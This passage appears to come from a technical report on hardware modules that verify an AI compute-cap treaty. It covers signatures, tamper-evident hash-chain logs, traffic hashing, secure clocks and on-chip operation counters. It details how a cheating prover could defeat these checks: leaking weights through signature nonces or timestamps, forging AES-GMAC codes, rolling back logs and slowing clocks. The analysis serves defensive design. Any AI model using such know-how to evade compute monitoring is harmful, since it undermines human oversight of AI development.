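The free choice of $k$ is also a risk to the prover. A malicious module could sign the same count repeatedly until the last ten bits of $r$ matched ten bits of a model weight. That would take about a thousand attempts, or 24 minutes with Wenger and Hutter's smaller signer running at 1 MHz, and the resulting signature would be valid. Two million modules could leak 2.5 MB a month this way. An honest module can calculate $k$ from the key and the message, but the prover cannot check that it does. Calculating $k$ this way also makes signatures repeatable, which helps an attacker who disturbs the chip, because a correct and a faulty signature made with the same $k$ can together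 reveal the key. ML-DSA has a repeatable and a randomised variant, and *Zirah* (2026), which describes a hardware signer, notes that the difference matters for such attacks.

Hash-based signatures can remove this free choice. In the simplest kind, the module creates two secret values for each bit of a 256-bit message hash and publishes the hashes of all 512 values. To sign, it reveals one value from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1, and anyone can hash the revealed values and compare the results with the published hashes. Each set of values can sign only once, because two signatures would reveal enough for the prover to forge a third. A module that reports monthly for ten years needs 120 sets. It can derive them from a 32-byte seed and join their public hashes in a tree, whose top hash is the public key. A common refinement shrinks each signature to about 2.4 KB. The public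 key fixes every value the module can reveal, so the module has no choice when it signs, provided the parties leave out the random value that standard versions mix into each message.

In return, the module has to keep a reliable record of which sets it has used. A prover that could roll back this record would get two signatures from one set. SLH-DSA, a standardised hash-based scheme, needs no such record, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long and require far more hashing.

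ML-DSA needs neither a shared key nor a record of past signatures, but it uses a lot of memory. In the variant that *Zirah* uses, the secret key is 4,032 bytes and a signature is 3,309 bytes. Signatures in the other two variants take 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, according to *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026). Storing the 4,032-byte key in SRAM would take about 194,000 transistors, over three times as many as Wenger and Hutter's whole ECDSA signer. The module could store a short seed and regenerate the key, but it would still need working memory to sign. Chip areas for the newer schemes are hard to compare. *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA* (2026) reports 0.24 and 0.51 mm² for two chips running a proposed alternative to SLH-DSA, but notes that the designs it compares count memory differently and that some figures leave out the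 processor.

| Algorithm | Circuit size | Secret key | Added to each report | Record of past use | Who could forge a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES authentication code | 2.4 kGE on top of shared circuitry, *A Cryptographic Processor for Low-Resource Devices* | 16 bytes | 16 bytes | None | The verifier, or anyone who steals the key from either end |
| ECDSA, 192-bit curve | 14.6 kGE including memory, Wenger and Hutter | 24 bytes | 48 bytes | None | Anyone who extracts the key, learns one $k$ or has a large quantum computer |
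| Hash-based, 128 reports | A hash circuit, its control logic and working memory | 32-byte seed | About 2.4 KB | Number of reports signed | Anyone who extracts the seed or winds back the record |
| ML-DSA-65 | Mostly memory: 194,000 transistors to hold the key | 4,032 bytes | 3,309 bytes | None | Anyone who extracts the key |

The hash-based scheme with a record looks like the best fit for one report a month. Its security depends only on a hash function, which quantum computers are not expected to break, and 128 antifuses could hold the record if the module burned one before each signature. It would be much less suitable for a verifier that wanted a signed count every second, because each module would use up 2.6 million sets a month. In that case, ECDSA is the smallest choice that avoids a shared key, as long as the parties are confident that nobody has a quantum computer that can break it.

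### Doing without a random number generator

Petrie cites a random number generator with only 70 transistors, built from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping with slightly irregular timing. An inspector can easily check so few transistors, but the circuit diagram doesn't show how unpredictable the timing is in a given chip. Testing the output doesn't settle this either, since Becker and colleagues' sabotaged generator passed its tests.

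Petrie therefore offers a block without a generator. It forms each nonce from its own identity number and a count of the licences it has used, and burns one antifuse per licence. Daily licences for five years take about 2,000 antifuses. This works because a nonce has to be unique but not secret. The weak point is that the high voltage that burns the antifuses comes from outside the block. An attacker who cut it off could freeze the count and reuse a licence, unless the block checked that the new antifuse had burned before accepting the licence. Petrie worries that some 10 KB of outgoing nonces could hide stolen data. He doesn't mention that the counter reduces this risk, because the prover can predict every bit of a nonce built from it and stop anything else from going out.

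A treaty module needs fewer random numbers than most security chips. *High-Speed True Random Number Generation with Logic Gates Only* (Dichtl and Golić, 2007) lists key generation, nonces, seeds for other generators and protection against side channels among the uses of random numbers. The verifier can supply the nonces, and the module can derive the values it needs for masking, which protects against side channels, from a stored seed. That leaves key generation, which can't rely on a counter because anyone can guess the counter's value.

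The prover and the verifier could create the key together. Before installation, each enters a secret random number from its own equipment, and the module hashes the two numbers into its seed. Each side knows only its own number, so neither can work out the key alone. The parties can also test this calculation, which they cannot do with a noise source. They choose some modules at random, reveal both numbers for each, recompute the public keys on their own computers and retire those modules. The odds of catching a cheat are the same as when a laboratory samples chips for trojans. The main difficulty is practical, because each side has to enter its number two million times without the other listening in.

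## Keeping logs in untrusted storage

If the verifier of the compute cap doubts a monthly total, it has no more detailed record to examine. Hourly counts would help, because inspectors could compare a suspicious week with other evidence, such as the data centre's electricity records. But a module that kept a 64-byte record for every hour over ten years would need 5.6 MB of memory, or about 269 million transistors of SRAM. The prover has plenty of disk space for these records, and the only objection to storing them there is that the prover could edit them.

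A hash chain removes most of that objection. The module keeps a counter $n$, the number of entries so far, and a hash $d$, the head of the chain. For each new entry $x_n$, the module:

1. adds one to the counter;
2. computes a new head from the counter, the entry and the old head, which it then overwrites:

$$d_n = H(n \,\|\, x_n \,\|\, d_{n-1}), \qquad d_0 = 0;$$

3. sends the entry to the prover's computer for storage.

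To check the log, the verifier sends a nonce, and the module signs it together with $n$ and $d_n$. The prover sends the entries, and the verifier repeats the calculation from $d_0$ and compares its result with the signed head. The prover has every entry, so it can run the same check before forwarding a report to confirm that the head contains no hidden data. A 256-bit head and a 64-bit counter take 1,920 transistors of SRAM, however long the log grows.

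### Five attacks on a three-entry log

Real hashes are numbers of up to 78 digits, so this example uses a toy hash that a reader can check by hand:

$$d_n = (n + 7x_n + 31d_{n-1}) \bmod 997.$$

It would be useless in practice because anyone could solve it for a false entry that fits. If the first three hourly counts are 40, 100 and 60, the heads are 281, 440 and 105, and the module holds $n = 3$ and $d_3 = 105$.

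| What the prover does | Log it hands over | Recomputed head | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40, 100, 60 | 105 | Nothing to expose |
| Alters entry 2 | 40, 10, 60 | 515 | The head |
| Deletes entry 2 | 40, 60 | 160 | The head |
| Swaps entries 2 and 3 | 40, 60, 100 | 678 | The head |
| Cuts off entry 3 | 40, 100 | 440 | A fresh report |
| Resets the module to its state after entry 2 and logs 5 instead of 60 | 40, 100, 5 | 717 | A counter that cannot go back, or an earlier report |

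Cutting off the end of the log is harder to catch than the first three attacks because 440 was once the correct head, and the prover may have kept a genuine signature on it. But a report signed over today's nonce has to contain 3 and 105.

Rollback is worse, because if the module saves its state in memory that the prover can restore to an earlier version, the module itself ends up holding 717 and will sign it with any nonce. A verifier that already holds a report of 3 and 105 would notice the conflict. But with monthly reports, the prover could train for 29 days and then reset the module to the start of the month. The counter must therefore be monotonic and stored in memory that nobody can roll back. With such a counter, the false count would become entry 4 after the reset, and the verifier would find entry 3 missing.

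Regular reports are still worth having because a prover that extracts the module's signing key can't change the heads the verifier already holds, even though it can sign any head from then on.

Petrie's antifuses could provide the counter, but burning one for every hourly entry would use 87,600 in ten years. Advancing the permanent counter once a day would use only 3,650, but the prover could then erase up to a day's entries by cutting the power. To remove the incentive to do this, the module could burn one more antifuse whenever it starts and record the restart in the log. The verifier would then count each restart as a full day of computing at top speed by the prover.

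### Moving the entries out of the module

The earliest of these designs kept its log inside the trusted device. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes a device, A2M, meant to stop a server from showing different histories to different clients, which is also a danger when several states verify one prover. A2M stores recent entries, each with a sequence number and a running hash, and signs answers about them. A client can check whether the server has cut off the end of the log by requesting the last entry and supplying a nonce.

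A treaty module should leave out the A2M feature that lets the server skip ahead in the numbering and supply the previous hash itself, because two logs can then have the same latest head but different earlier entries. Chun and colleagues considered five places to put A2M, including inside an operating system's isolation software. Only dedicated hardware and a separate trusted service remained secure against a malicious owner of the machine, and a treaty module has to be designed for that case.

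The published tests of A2M ran it as software. In a file-storage test on servers that already replicated their data to survive faults, A2M slowed the system by 1.8 to 4.1 percent with message authentication codes and by 47.5 to 118.4 percent with signatures. These figures can't be used to predict how much a chip would slow the system, but another test suggests that waiting for the trusted device can easily take longer than its arithmetic. Raising the added delay per A2M request from a microsecond to a millisecond made the two versions with authentication codes take about 4 and 6.5 times as long.

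Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, moved the entries into ordinary storage. Their device keeps little more than a counter and a key. For each entry it signs the entry's hash together with the old and new counter values, so no two entries can ever claim the same step. They also proved that this is close to the minimum. A device that must accept $n$ entries with fewer than $\log_2 n$ bits of memory has fewer than $n$ possible states, so it must accept two of the entries in the same state. It then has no memory of the first when it signs the second, and the owner can hide the first. Ten years of hourly entries need 17 bits by this rule. (Antifuses need so many more because each can change only once.)

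On a smartcard, TrInc took 188 milliseconds to add an entry, while A2M, as Levin and colleagues rebuilt it on the same card, took 552. TrInc looked up an existing entry in 0.012 milliseconds, against 304 for A2M, because it doesn't use the card for lookups. TrInc was slower at deleting old entries, taking 188 milliseconds against 29. A device that can add five entries a second is easily fast enough for hourly counts.

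TrInc, however, signs too often for the compute cap. Ten years of hourly signing with the hash-based signatures that suited monthly reports would produce about 210 MB per module. A hash chain needs one signature a month but requires storing a 256-bit head.

If the power fails after the counter advances but before the prover's disk has saved the entry, an honest prover cannot produce the entry and looks guilty. TrInc guards against this by keeping its most recent signed statements, perhaps ten, so that the owner can fetch them again. This is worth copying in the treaty module, where ten hourly entries would add 640 bytes of permanent memory.

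### Proof length in chains and trees

To prove that an old entry belongs to a chain, the logger must supply everything that came after it, up to a head the verifier trusts. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a tree. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until only the top hash remains. To prove one entry among eight, the logger supplies three hashes, one for the neighbouring entry, one for the neighbouring pair and one for the other four entries. The verifier combines them with the entry and checks that the result equals the top hash. A similar proof shows that today's log extends last month's without changing it. Trillian, a log system described in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, uses the same tree structure.

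In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed 3,100 bytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while a hash chain would need 40 million hashes on average. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere. They also reported more than 8,000 audits a second.

Their system does not rely on trusted hardware. The logger may be entirely dishonest, so whoever submits an event must pass the signed top hash to auditors, who must compare the hashes they receive. At least one auditor must be honest. States could adopt this arrangement by treaty, but a module with a reliable counter can hold only one history, so the comparison would be unnecessary.

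A chain is good enough for the compute cap. The verifier holds a head for each month, so the prover can settle a dispute about one hour by handing over at most 744 entries, or 48 KB. With a tree covering all ten years, the prover would need to hand over only 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, but this saving is small. Privacy is a better reason to use a tree, because the prover can reveal the disputed hour and keep the rest of the month's counts secret. The prover would have to add a random number to each entry, since anyone could otherwise guess a count from its hash. A tree also requires the module to store the top hash of every completed branch, which takes up to 16 hashes, or about 25,000 transistors, compared with 1,536 for a single head.

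### Hashing a 400 Gbit/s link

Some verification designs log much more than counts. They hash all the traffic on a data centre's network links so the verifier can later check what the chips computed. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of benchmarks written up as a lab notebook, tested whether off-the-shelf equipment can hash a 400 Gbit/s link, which carries 50 GB per second.

The work depends heavily on the size of the frames, the units in which Ethernet sends data. The smallest frame has 64 bytes and takes up 84 on the wire, so a full link can carry 595 million frames a second. Amodo Design ran its tests on a server with 32 processor cores, each able to run two threads. With test data already in memory and all 64 threads busy, the fastest algorithm, SipHash-1-3-128, exceeded 400 Gbit/s at every frame size. Live traffic was harder because the server also had to receive each frame.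 The table gives the number of threads needed in the live tests and the size of the log if the device stores a 32-byte hash for every frame on a full link.

| Frame size | Frames per second | AES-GMAC and SipHash | BLAKE3 | Log per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 595 million | Fell behind | Fell behind | 1,650 TB |
| 512 bytes | 94 million | Fell behind | Fell behind | 260 TB |
| 1,500 bytes | 33 million | SipHash 48 threads, AES-GMAC by 63 | Fell behind | 91 TB |
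| 4,096 bytes | 12 million | AES-GMAC 16 threads, SipHash 32 | Fell behind | 34 TB |
| 9,000 bytes | 5.5 million | Kept up | Kept up | 15 TB |

Amodo Design thinks 64 physical cores might be enough for 512-byte frames. With 64-byte frames, even the machine generating the traffic couldn't fill the link.

An accelerated network card, Nvidia's BlueField-3, did no better. Its cryptographic engine levelled off at 162 Gbit/s for every frame size, because each frame has to travel from the card's memory to the engine and back. Nvidia advertises 400 Gbit/s for a mode that avoids this round trip, but in that mode software can read only whether a frame passed its check and can't extract the code. Amodo Design hasn't yet tested the remaining option, an FPGA, but expects some verification plans to need one or a custom chip, particularly if they cover more than 10,000 links.

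A 32-core server running Linux is far too large for a trusted base that both sides must inspect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting each side rely on its own processors. The verifier's processor computes the hashes, and a passive optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that processor sends out. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and checks that the verifier's processor sent out nothing else.

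The device can also hash traffic in batches. One 32-byte hash per second produces 2.8 MB a day, compared with 91 TB if each 1,500-byte frame is hashed separately. Batching greatly reduces the data the verifier receives but hardly changes how much the prover must store. The prover has to keep the traffic itself, because a hash is useless without the data it was computed from, and a full link carries 4,300 TB a day.

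Larger batches increase the amount of data the prover has to produce for each check. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1 percent of its records. Answering those challenges takes 4.8 MB if each record is a 1,500-byte frame, but 160 TB if each is a full second of traffic. With a hash tree inside each batch, the device sends the verifier only the top hash, and the prover can prove any single frame with 25 more hashes (800 bytes) instead of producing the whole batch. The device still has to hash every frame, so the tree doesn't reduce the number of processor cores it needs.

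### Why the fastest codes are a poor choice

SipHash and AES-GMAC, the algorithms that performed best, are message authentication codes, so they resist forgery only by people who don't have the key. Amodo Design counts the key as a possible advantage, because only the verifier's device could then produce a valid code. But the prover also needs the key, because it has to recompute the codes to check that they contain no stolen data.

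With the key, forging a match for AES-GMAC takes one multiplication. The algorithm cuts the data into 16-byte blocks and combines them with a secret value $g$ that it derives from the key. For a frame of two blocks, the code is

$$t = x_1 g^3 + x_2 g^2 + c,$$

where $c$ collects the terms that don't depend on the contents. Addition here means comparing bits and writing 1 where they differ, so adding a value twice cancels it. To replace $x_1$ with a false block $x_1'$, the prover changes the second block to

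$$x_2' = x_2 + (x_1 + x_1')\,g,$$

and the code stays the same. All it needs is 16 bytes somewhere in the frame that it can choose freely. Amodo Design demonstrates the same kind of forgery on CRC32, an error-checking code with no key, by changing a transfer of 1000 to 9000 and adjusting some padding to restore the original code. It rejects CRC32 for that reason, and the objection applies equally to AES-GMAC once the prover has the key.

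Keeping the key from the prover may not help. Amodo Design wants identical frames to produce identical codes, which means reusing the same $c$. A prover that can see the codes could then send two frames that differ only in $x_2$, add their codes to cancel $c$, and solve for $g$. Secrecy also leaves the prover less protected, because without the key it can't tell a genuine code from stolen data that looks random. With 16-byte codes for 1,500-byte frames, the codes could carry about 526 MB of stolen data a second.

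SipHash has no such simple algebra, but its designers did not intend it to resist collisions once the key is known. Its 128-bit codes are also too short to prevent a deliberate search for collisions, which takes about $2^{64}$ attempts. If each of the prover's 100,000 AI chips made a billion attempts a second, the search would take about two days. The codes are long enough to prevent accidental collisions. On a link full of 64-byte frames, the first would occur after more than 1,200 years, compared with about nine seconds for 64-bit codes.

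An ordinary 256-bit hash with no key avoids all of this, since both sides can compute it and neither can forge it. BLAKE3 is such a hash, and its poor results come mainly from short inputs. In the tests on data in memory, it ran faster than 400 Gbit/s on inputs longer than about 4 KB. Joining frames into long batches before hashing might make it fast enough, though nobody has shown this with live traffic.

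### Lost records and unlogged events

A hash chain can prove that an entry is missing but cannot restore it. If the prover's disk fails, or the prover destroys it and blames a fault, the verifier knows only that entry 2 existed. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest logger from destroying records, and rely on backup copies instead.

Lost entries are manageable for the compute cap. If every entry contains the running total as well as the hourly count, the verifier loses some detail when an entry is lost but still has the total. The verifier could also keep backups encrypted with the prover's key, since ten years of hourly entries from two million modules come to only 11 TB. Traffic logs are far too large to back up this way. An agreement that relied on them would have to specify how long the prover must keep the data and how much it may lose before the loss counts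 as a violation. Otherwise, a prover could run a forbidden workload, log it faithfully and then wipe the disks. The verifier would also have to request random records throughout the retention period to detect deletions.

The chain also cannot show that every event reached the module. If a chip sends its results over a cable that bypasses the hashing device, the log will pass every check and still omit them. Cankaya and colleagues say their whole design depends on the device being the only route for data out of the data centre, and they list radio emissions, power lines and heat among the other possible routes. Hourly entries help a little, because if a module records a count of zero, its chip was idle or disconnected, and inspectors can visit to find out which. But hourly entries cannot reveal a chip that never had a module, since it leaves none.

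## Timekeeping for rate limits, logs and location checks

The hourly log needs something to mark the end of each hour. A specification might simply ask for "secure time" at this point, but that phrase can mean four things, and they require different hardware:

- Order is whether entry 2 came before entry 3. The module's monotonic counter already records this.
- Elapsed time is the interval between two events. A module needs it to close a log entry every hour, or to limit the chip to a certain number of operations a day.
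- Calendar time is the date and hour. A module needs it to enforce a licence that expires on 1 June.
- Response time is how long a device takes to answer a challenge, often in microseconds. Location checks use it to estimate distance.

Response time can also show where data are stored. Cankaya estimates that a server reads its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds but takes one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. A slow answer could therefore reveal that a prover keeps the data elsewhere. The verifier's device sends the challenge and times the answer, so the answering device needs no clock.

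| Need | Functions that use it | Smallest trusted part in the module |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Logs, rejection of reused licences | Monotonic counter |
| Elapsed time | Hourly entries, limits that the module enforces itself | Oscillator and a circuit that counts its pulses |
| Calendar time | Expiry by date, comparison with outside records | Battery-backed clock, or none if the verifier dates each report |
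| Response time | Location and memory checks | None, because the verifier's device holds the timer |

### Drift of a crystal clock

Most electronic clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal. A crystal accurate to 20 parts per million can gain or lose 20 microseconds every second, which adds up to

$$86{,}400 \times 20 \times 10^{-6} \approx 1.7 \text{ seconds a day},$$

or about 10.5 minutes a year.

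This drift hardly matters for the compute cap. An hourly entry would cover 0.07 seconds too much or too little, and the running total would still be correct. After ten years the log could be an hour and three quarters out of step with the data centre's electricity records, but the verifier can correct for that using the arrival times of the monthly reports. In a location check, the drift over a two-microsecond response is only 0.04 nanoseconds, and random variation in the reply time is a much bigger problem.

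The counting circuit is also small. A watch crystal vibrates 32,768 times a second, so a 15-bit counter can convert its pulses to seconds, and another 32 bits can count seconds for 136 years. At 24 transistors per one-bit register, the 47 registers take 1,128 transistors, and the logic that adds one to the count brings the total to perhaps 2,000. However, the crystal is normally a separate part outside the chip, in a building the prover controls.

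### Attacks on the clock

The prover could replace the crystal with a signal generator and run the clock at any speed. Slowing the clock would postpone an expiry date, and speeding it up would loosen a daily limit, so that at double speed the module would allow two days' operations every day. An oscillator inside the chip is harder to replace, but its speed varies much more with temperature and voltage. The module could compare the oscillator's speed with the clock's and raise an alarm if the ratio changed sharply, which would detect large changes in clock speed but miss small ones.

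Cutting the power stops a clock that has no battery. A daily limit still works if the AI chip can't run without the module, because the chip does no work while the clock is stopped. But an expiry date would be enforced late, so a 30-day licence would last 30 weeks if the prover switched the module on for only one day a week. A battery prevents this only until the prover disconnects it, so the module also has to detect and report that its clock has restarted.

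A module could instead ask a remote server for the time. The prover could then record a signed message giving the time on 1 May and replay it in June, unless the module's request included a nonce that the server had to sign. A nonce doesn't prevent delay, because cryptography can protect the data in an answer but can't make the answer arrive promptly (Anwar, Garcia and colleagues, 2019, *Securing Time in Untrusted Operating Systems with TimeSeal*).

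The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use to set their clocks, tries to correct for ordinary delays. The module notes when it sends its request ($T_1$) and receives the reply ($T_4$), and the server notes when it receives the request ($T_2$) and replies ($T_3$). The module then corrects its clock by

$$\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)}{2}.$$

This assumes that the request and the reply take equally long to arrive. If the prover delays the reply by ten minutes, $\theta$ falls by 300 seconds and the module sets its clock five minutes slow. The module could limit the error to half a second by rejecting any reply that takes more than a second. But it has to time that second with its own oscillator, so a prover that had slowed the oscillator tenfold could delay the reply by almost ten seconds.

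### How existing secure clocks have fared

Trusted platform modules (TPMs) show how much a clock's owner can interfere with it. Segall explains in *Other TPM Features* that the older generation had no clock. Instead, it counted ticks within a session, usually since the last start-up, and paired the count with a session nonce so that nobody would compare counts from different sessions.

TPM 2.0 has a clock that counts only the milliseconds for which the chip has had power. According to the tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the chip reports this count, the number of resets and restarts, and a flag that shows whether the clock is safe to rely on. The flag is needed because the chip saves its clock to permanent memory only at intervals, so a sudden power cut can set the clock back.

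The manual page *tpm2_clockrateadjust(1)* describes a command that speeds up or slows down the clock to help it match real time. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) puts the range at 32.5 percent in either direction. At the slowest setting, a 30-day licence would last 44 days. Another command sets the clock directly. The code in TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), the industry standard for these chips, lets this command move the clock forward but not back. That protects an expiry date, but it would let the prover move the clock ahead and collect years of daily allowance at once. A treaty module could copy the reset counts and the flag but should leave out both commands.

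Intel built a more ambitious clock for SGX, which lets a program run partly inside an enclave, a protected area that the computer's operating system cannot read or alter. Cen and Zhang, in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (2017), describe a service that gave enclaves the number of seconds since a reference point, but not the date. The time came from a battery-backed clock in a separate management engine. Whenever that clock restarted, for example after someone changed the battery, the engine generated a new random value called an epoch. An enclave could compare the epochs of two readings and reject the interval between them if the epochs differed. A treaty module with a battery should also generate a new epoch whenever its clock restarts.

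A clock can add a lot to the trusted base. An enclave that used this service also had to rely on the management engine's firmware, a Java program loaded into that engine, two further enclaves and a certificate from an Intel server. The service was also fragile. Apache Teaclave's *Acquiring Trusted timestamp from Intel ME in SGX enclave* reports that the engine started properly on one server but not on another with the same motherboard.

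Intel removed the time service from all Linux platforms in version 2.9 of the SGX software, according to its support notice *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*. Bettinger and colleagues date the service's deprecation to 2020. Intel suggests using a remote time source or a TPM instead. It also states that enclaves on server hardware do not have the service. The service remained available on Windows 10, but Intel expects to stop updating the Windows software by the end of 2026. A treaty that relied on a vendor's time service for ten years would risk the vendor withdrawing it.

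TimeSeal was one of the systems affected, because it took its basic time from Intel's service. Anwar and colleagues had designed it to give enclaves a trustworthy measure of elapsed time, and it used several counting threads to guard against delays.

Later designs use other sources of time. T3E gets signed timestamps from a TPM, which takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and lets a program use each timestamp only a limited number of times. If an attacker delays the next timestamp, the program stalls and its users may notice. In *TriHaRd*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) object that the right limit depends on the program, the hardware and the workload. T3E also relies on the TPM's clock, which can be adjusted.

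*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) spreads timekeeping over several enclaves. Each one counts time with its processor's own counter and, after any interruption, requests the time from another enclave or a remote server. Bettinger and colleagues built a public version and attacked it during calibration, when the server answers some of an enclave's requests immediately and others after a one-second wait. An attacker can tell the encrypted messages apart by how long the answers take. Delaying only the one-second answers by 100 milliseconds made the enclave treat 1.1 seconds of ticks as one second, so its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second, or more than two hours a day. Delaying only the immediate answers made the clock gain 113 milliseconds every second. That error spread to honest machines, because a Triad enclave adopts another enclave's time whenever it is later than its own.

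TriHaRd closes that route by letting enclaves check each other's clocks but not change them. In tests with one machine in three under attack, the attacked clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time but was available only 60 percent of the time. This is an improvement, but TriHaRd needs a remote time server and an honest majority of machines, and in a treaty the prover owns every machine in the data centre. Nasrullah and Anwar, in *Trusted Timing Services with TIMEGUARD*, also defend against a hostile operating system, which is a much weaker opponent than a state that can open the computer and change the crystal.

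### Dating events with nonces

The verifier has its own reliable clocks, so the module can often do without one. Suppose the verifier sends a nonce at noon on 1 May and the module adds it to the log. Nobody could have known the nonce earlier, so every entry after it must have been made after noon. If the verifier receives a signed report at 12:05 the next day, every entry the report covers must have been made before then. The entries between the nonce and the report were therefore made within 24 hours and five minutes.

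Delaying the messages only widens this window, and the verifier knows exactly how wide it is. The verifier can also calculate the chip's average speed by dividing the increase in the count by the length of the window. The five minutes add about 0.35 percent uncertainty.

Daily reports require more signatures, so the hash-based scheme would need about 3,650 one-time sets of values over ten years instead of 120. If the module already burns an antifuse each day for its log counter, the same antifuse could record which set it has used, as long as the module signs only once per antifuse. The hourly entries don't need an internal clock either. The prover's computer can signal the module to close each entry, and a late signal produces an entry that covers more than an hour. Such entries can't be dated individually, but the total for the window remains reliable.

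### Timestamps on receipt

Cankaya bars his network tap, the device that hashes a data centre's traffic, from sending timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data. Instead, the prover and the verifier each record when each hash arrives. If the tap stamped each hash to the nanosecond and the prover could check the stamp only to the nearest millisecond, a malicious tap could choose the last six digits freely and hide about 20 bits in each timestamp. With one hash a second from each of 10,000 links, the tap's maker could extract 2.2 GB a day, enough to steal an 800 GB model in about a year. Timestamps in whole seconds would leave almost no room for hidden data, because the prover could check them against its own clock, but they would add little to the recorded arrival times.

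The time at which a hash leaves the tap can also carry hidden data. Cankaya therefore passes everything through a gateway, controlled by the prover, that can resend the hashes in batches or at random times. If the gateway sends one batch a minute, the verifier can date a hash only to within about a minute, which is precise enough for a compute cap but not for measuring response times. The timer for a response check therefore has to sit inside the data centre, on the tap's side of the gateway. It could report only whether the answer met an agreed deadline, so that the exact response time, which could also carry hidden data, stays inside.

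### Allowances counted in operations

A module that can stop the chip can enforce a limit without measuring time. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each security block has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on and, once a licence has topped it up, falls by one with every authorised operation. Whenever the allowance is zero, the block halts the circuitry it controls until a new licence arrives. The prover gains nothing by slowing a clock, because the limit doesn't depend on one, and cutting the power only loses the remaining allowance.

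For the compute cap, a licence for 30 days at full speed would allow about $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. A module that counts operations in billions needs only 42 bits to store that number. To hold a chip to half speed on average, the verifier could license half as many operations each month. The chip might use them all in the first 15 days, but it would then have to wait for the next licence, which the verifier would issue according to its own calendar.

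Because unused operations don't expire, a chip running at a tenth of its full speed would take ten months to use up a month's allowance. A prover could also collect licences for a year while its chips sat idle, then use the whole balance in one secret run. The module should therefore cap the balance. With a cap of 30 days' operations, a prover that broke off contact could complete about a quarter of the forbidden 116-day run on 100,000 chips. With a cap of one day, it could complete less than 1 percent, but an ordinary network failure might then stop every chip in the data centre. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as a backup.

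### What the verifier loses without a clock

A module with no clock cannot enforce a date while it is out of contact. If a licence ends on 1 June and the prover disconnects the data centre on 20 May, the chips can keep running after 1 June until their allowance runs out. A battery-backed clock could stop them on 1 June, but the parties would have to trust the oscillator, the battery and the circuit that detects resets, and someone would have to replace batteries in up to two million modules. A small cap on the allowance limits this risk with much less hardware.

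The verifier also can't tell when something happened between two contacts. If the compute cap took effect at midnight and the contacts were at noon the day before and noon the day after, a large count could reflect legal work before midnight or a violation after it. For a deadline it knows about, the verifier can request one report just before and another just after. For an unexpected event, such as a suspicious surge in a data centre's electricity use, it can only compare the surge with the total for the whole window.

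## Counting how much computation a chip has done

The compute cap described so far relies on the module receiving a correct count of computation. There are two ways to obtain one. A counter on each chip can add up arithmetic operations as the chip performs them, or the verifier can account for chip-hours across whole data centres. To account for chip-hours, the prover declares what every chip did in every hour, the verifier checks a sample of the declarations, and the two sides work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run. The on-chip counter enlarges the trusted base but has a smaller margin of error than chip-hour accounting.

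### Size of the counter

A chip that does $10^{15}$ operations a second fills a 64-bit counter in

$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^{15}} \approx 18{,}400 \text{ seconds},$$

or about five hours. A year's work comes to $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which takes 75 bits. At 24 transistors per bit, the register needs only 1,800.

No circuit can add one to a register $10^{15}$ times a second, so the module has to count in larger units. Suppose the chip has 500 matrix units that run at 2 GHz, and each starts one instruction per cycle. Each instruction multiplies two 8×8 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 512 multiplications and 512 additions. The module can count instructions, which makes the register ten bits shorter, and the verifier can multiply the count by 1,024 to get the number of operations. But the module still has to add up signals from 500 units in every cycle. That takes about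 500 one-bit adders, which typically have 28 transistors each, for a total of 14,000. This circuit is about nine times the size of the register, but still much smaller than the signing circuit.

### The signals that feed the counter

The total is correct only if every matrix unit signals every instruction. A scheduler on the chip issues the instruction, the matrix unit carries it out, the counter records it and firmware passes the total to the signing circuit. Sabotage at any of these steps produces a low total with a valid signature:

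- The matrix unit could obey an undocumented instruction that multiplies matrices without sending a signal.
- If the signal comes from the scheduler, one recorded instruction could make the unit repeat its work many times.
- A counter that runs on a slower clock than the matrix units would miss signals.
- The firmware could pause or reset the counter.

The trusted base includes all of these parts, which belong to a chip that has tens of billions of transistors and is designed for speed.

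Current AI chips already have such counters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a RAND analysis that lists counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and link traffic on Nvidia's H100. But these counters were made for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. FlexHEG, a more ambitious proposal, would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip. He judges that on-chip metering still requires research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread deployment four more years.

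Building the counter into the AI chip also makes mistakes expensive. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers typically can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

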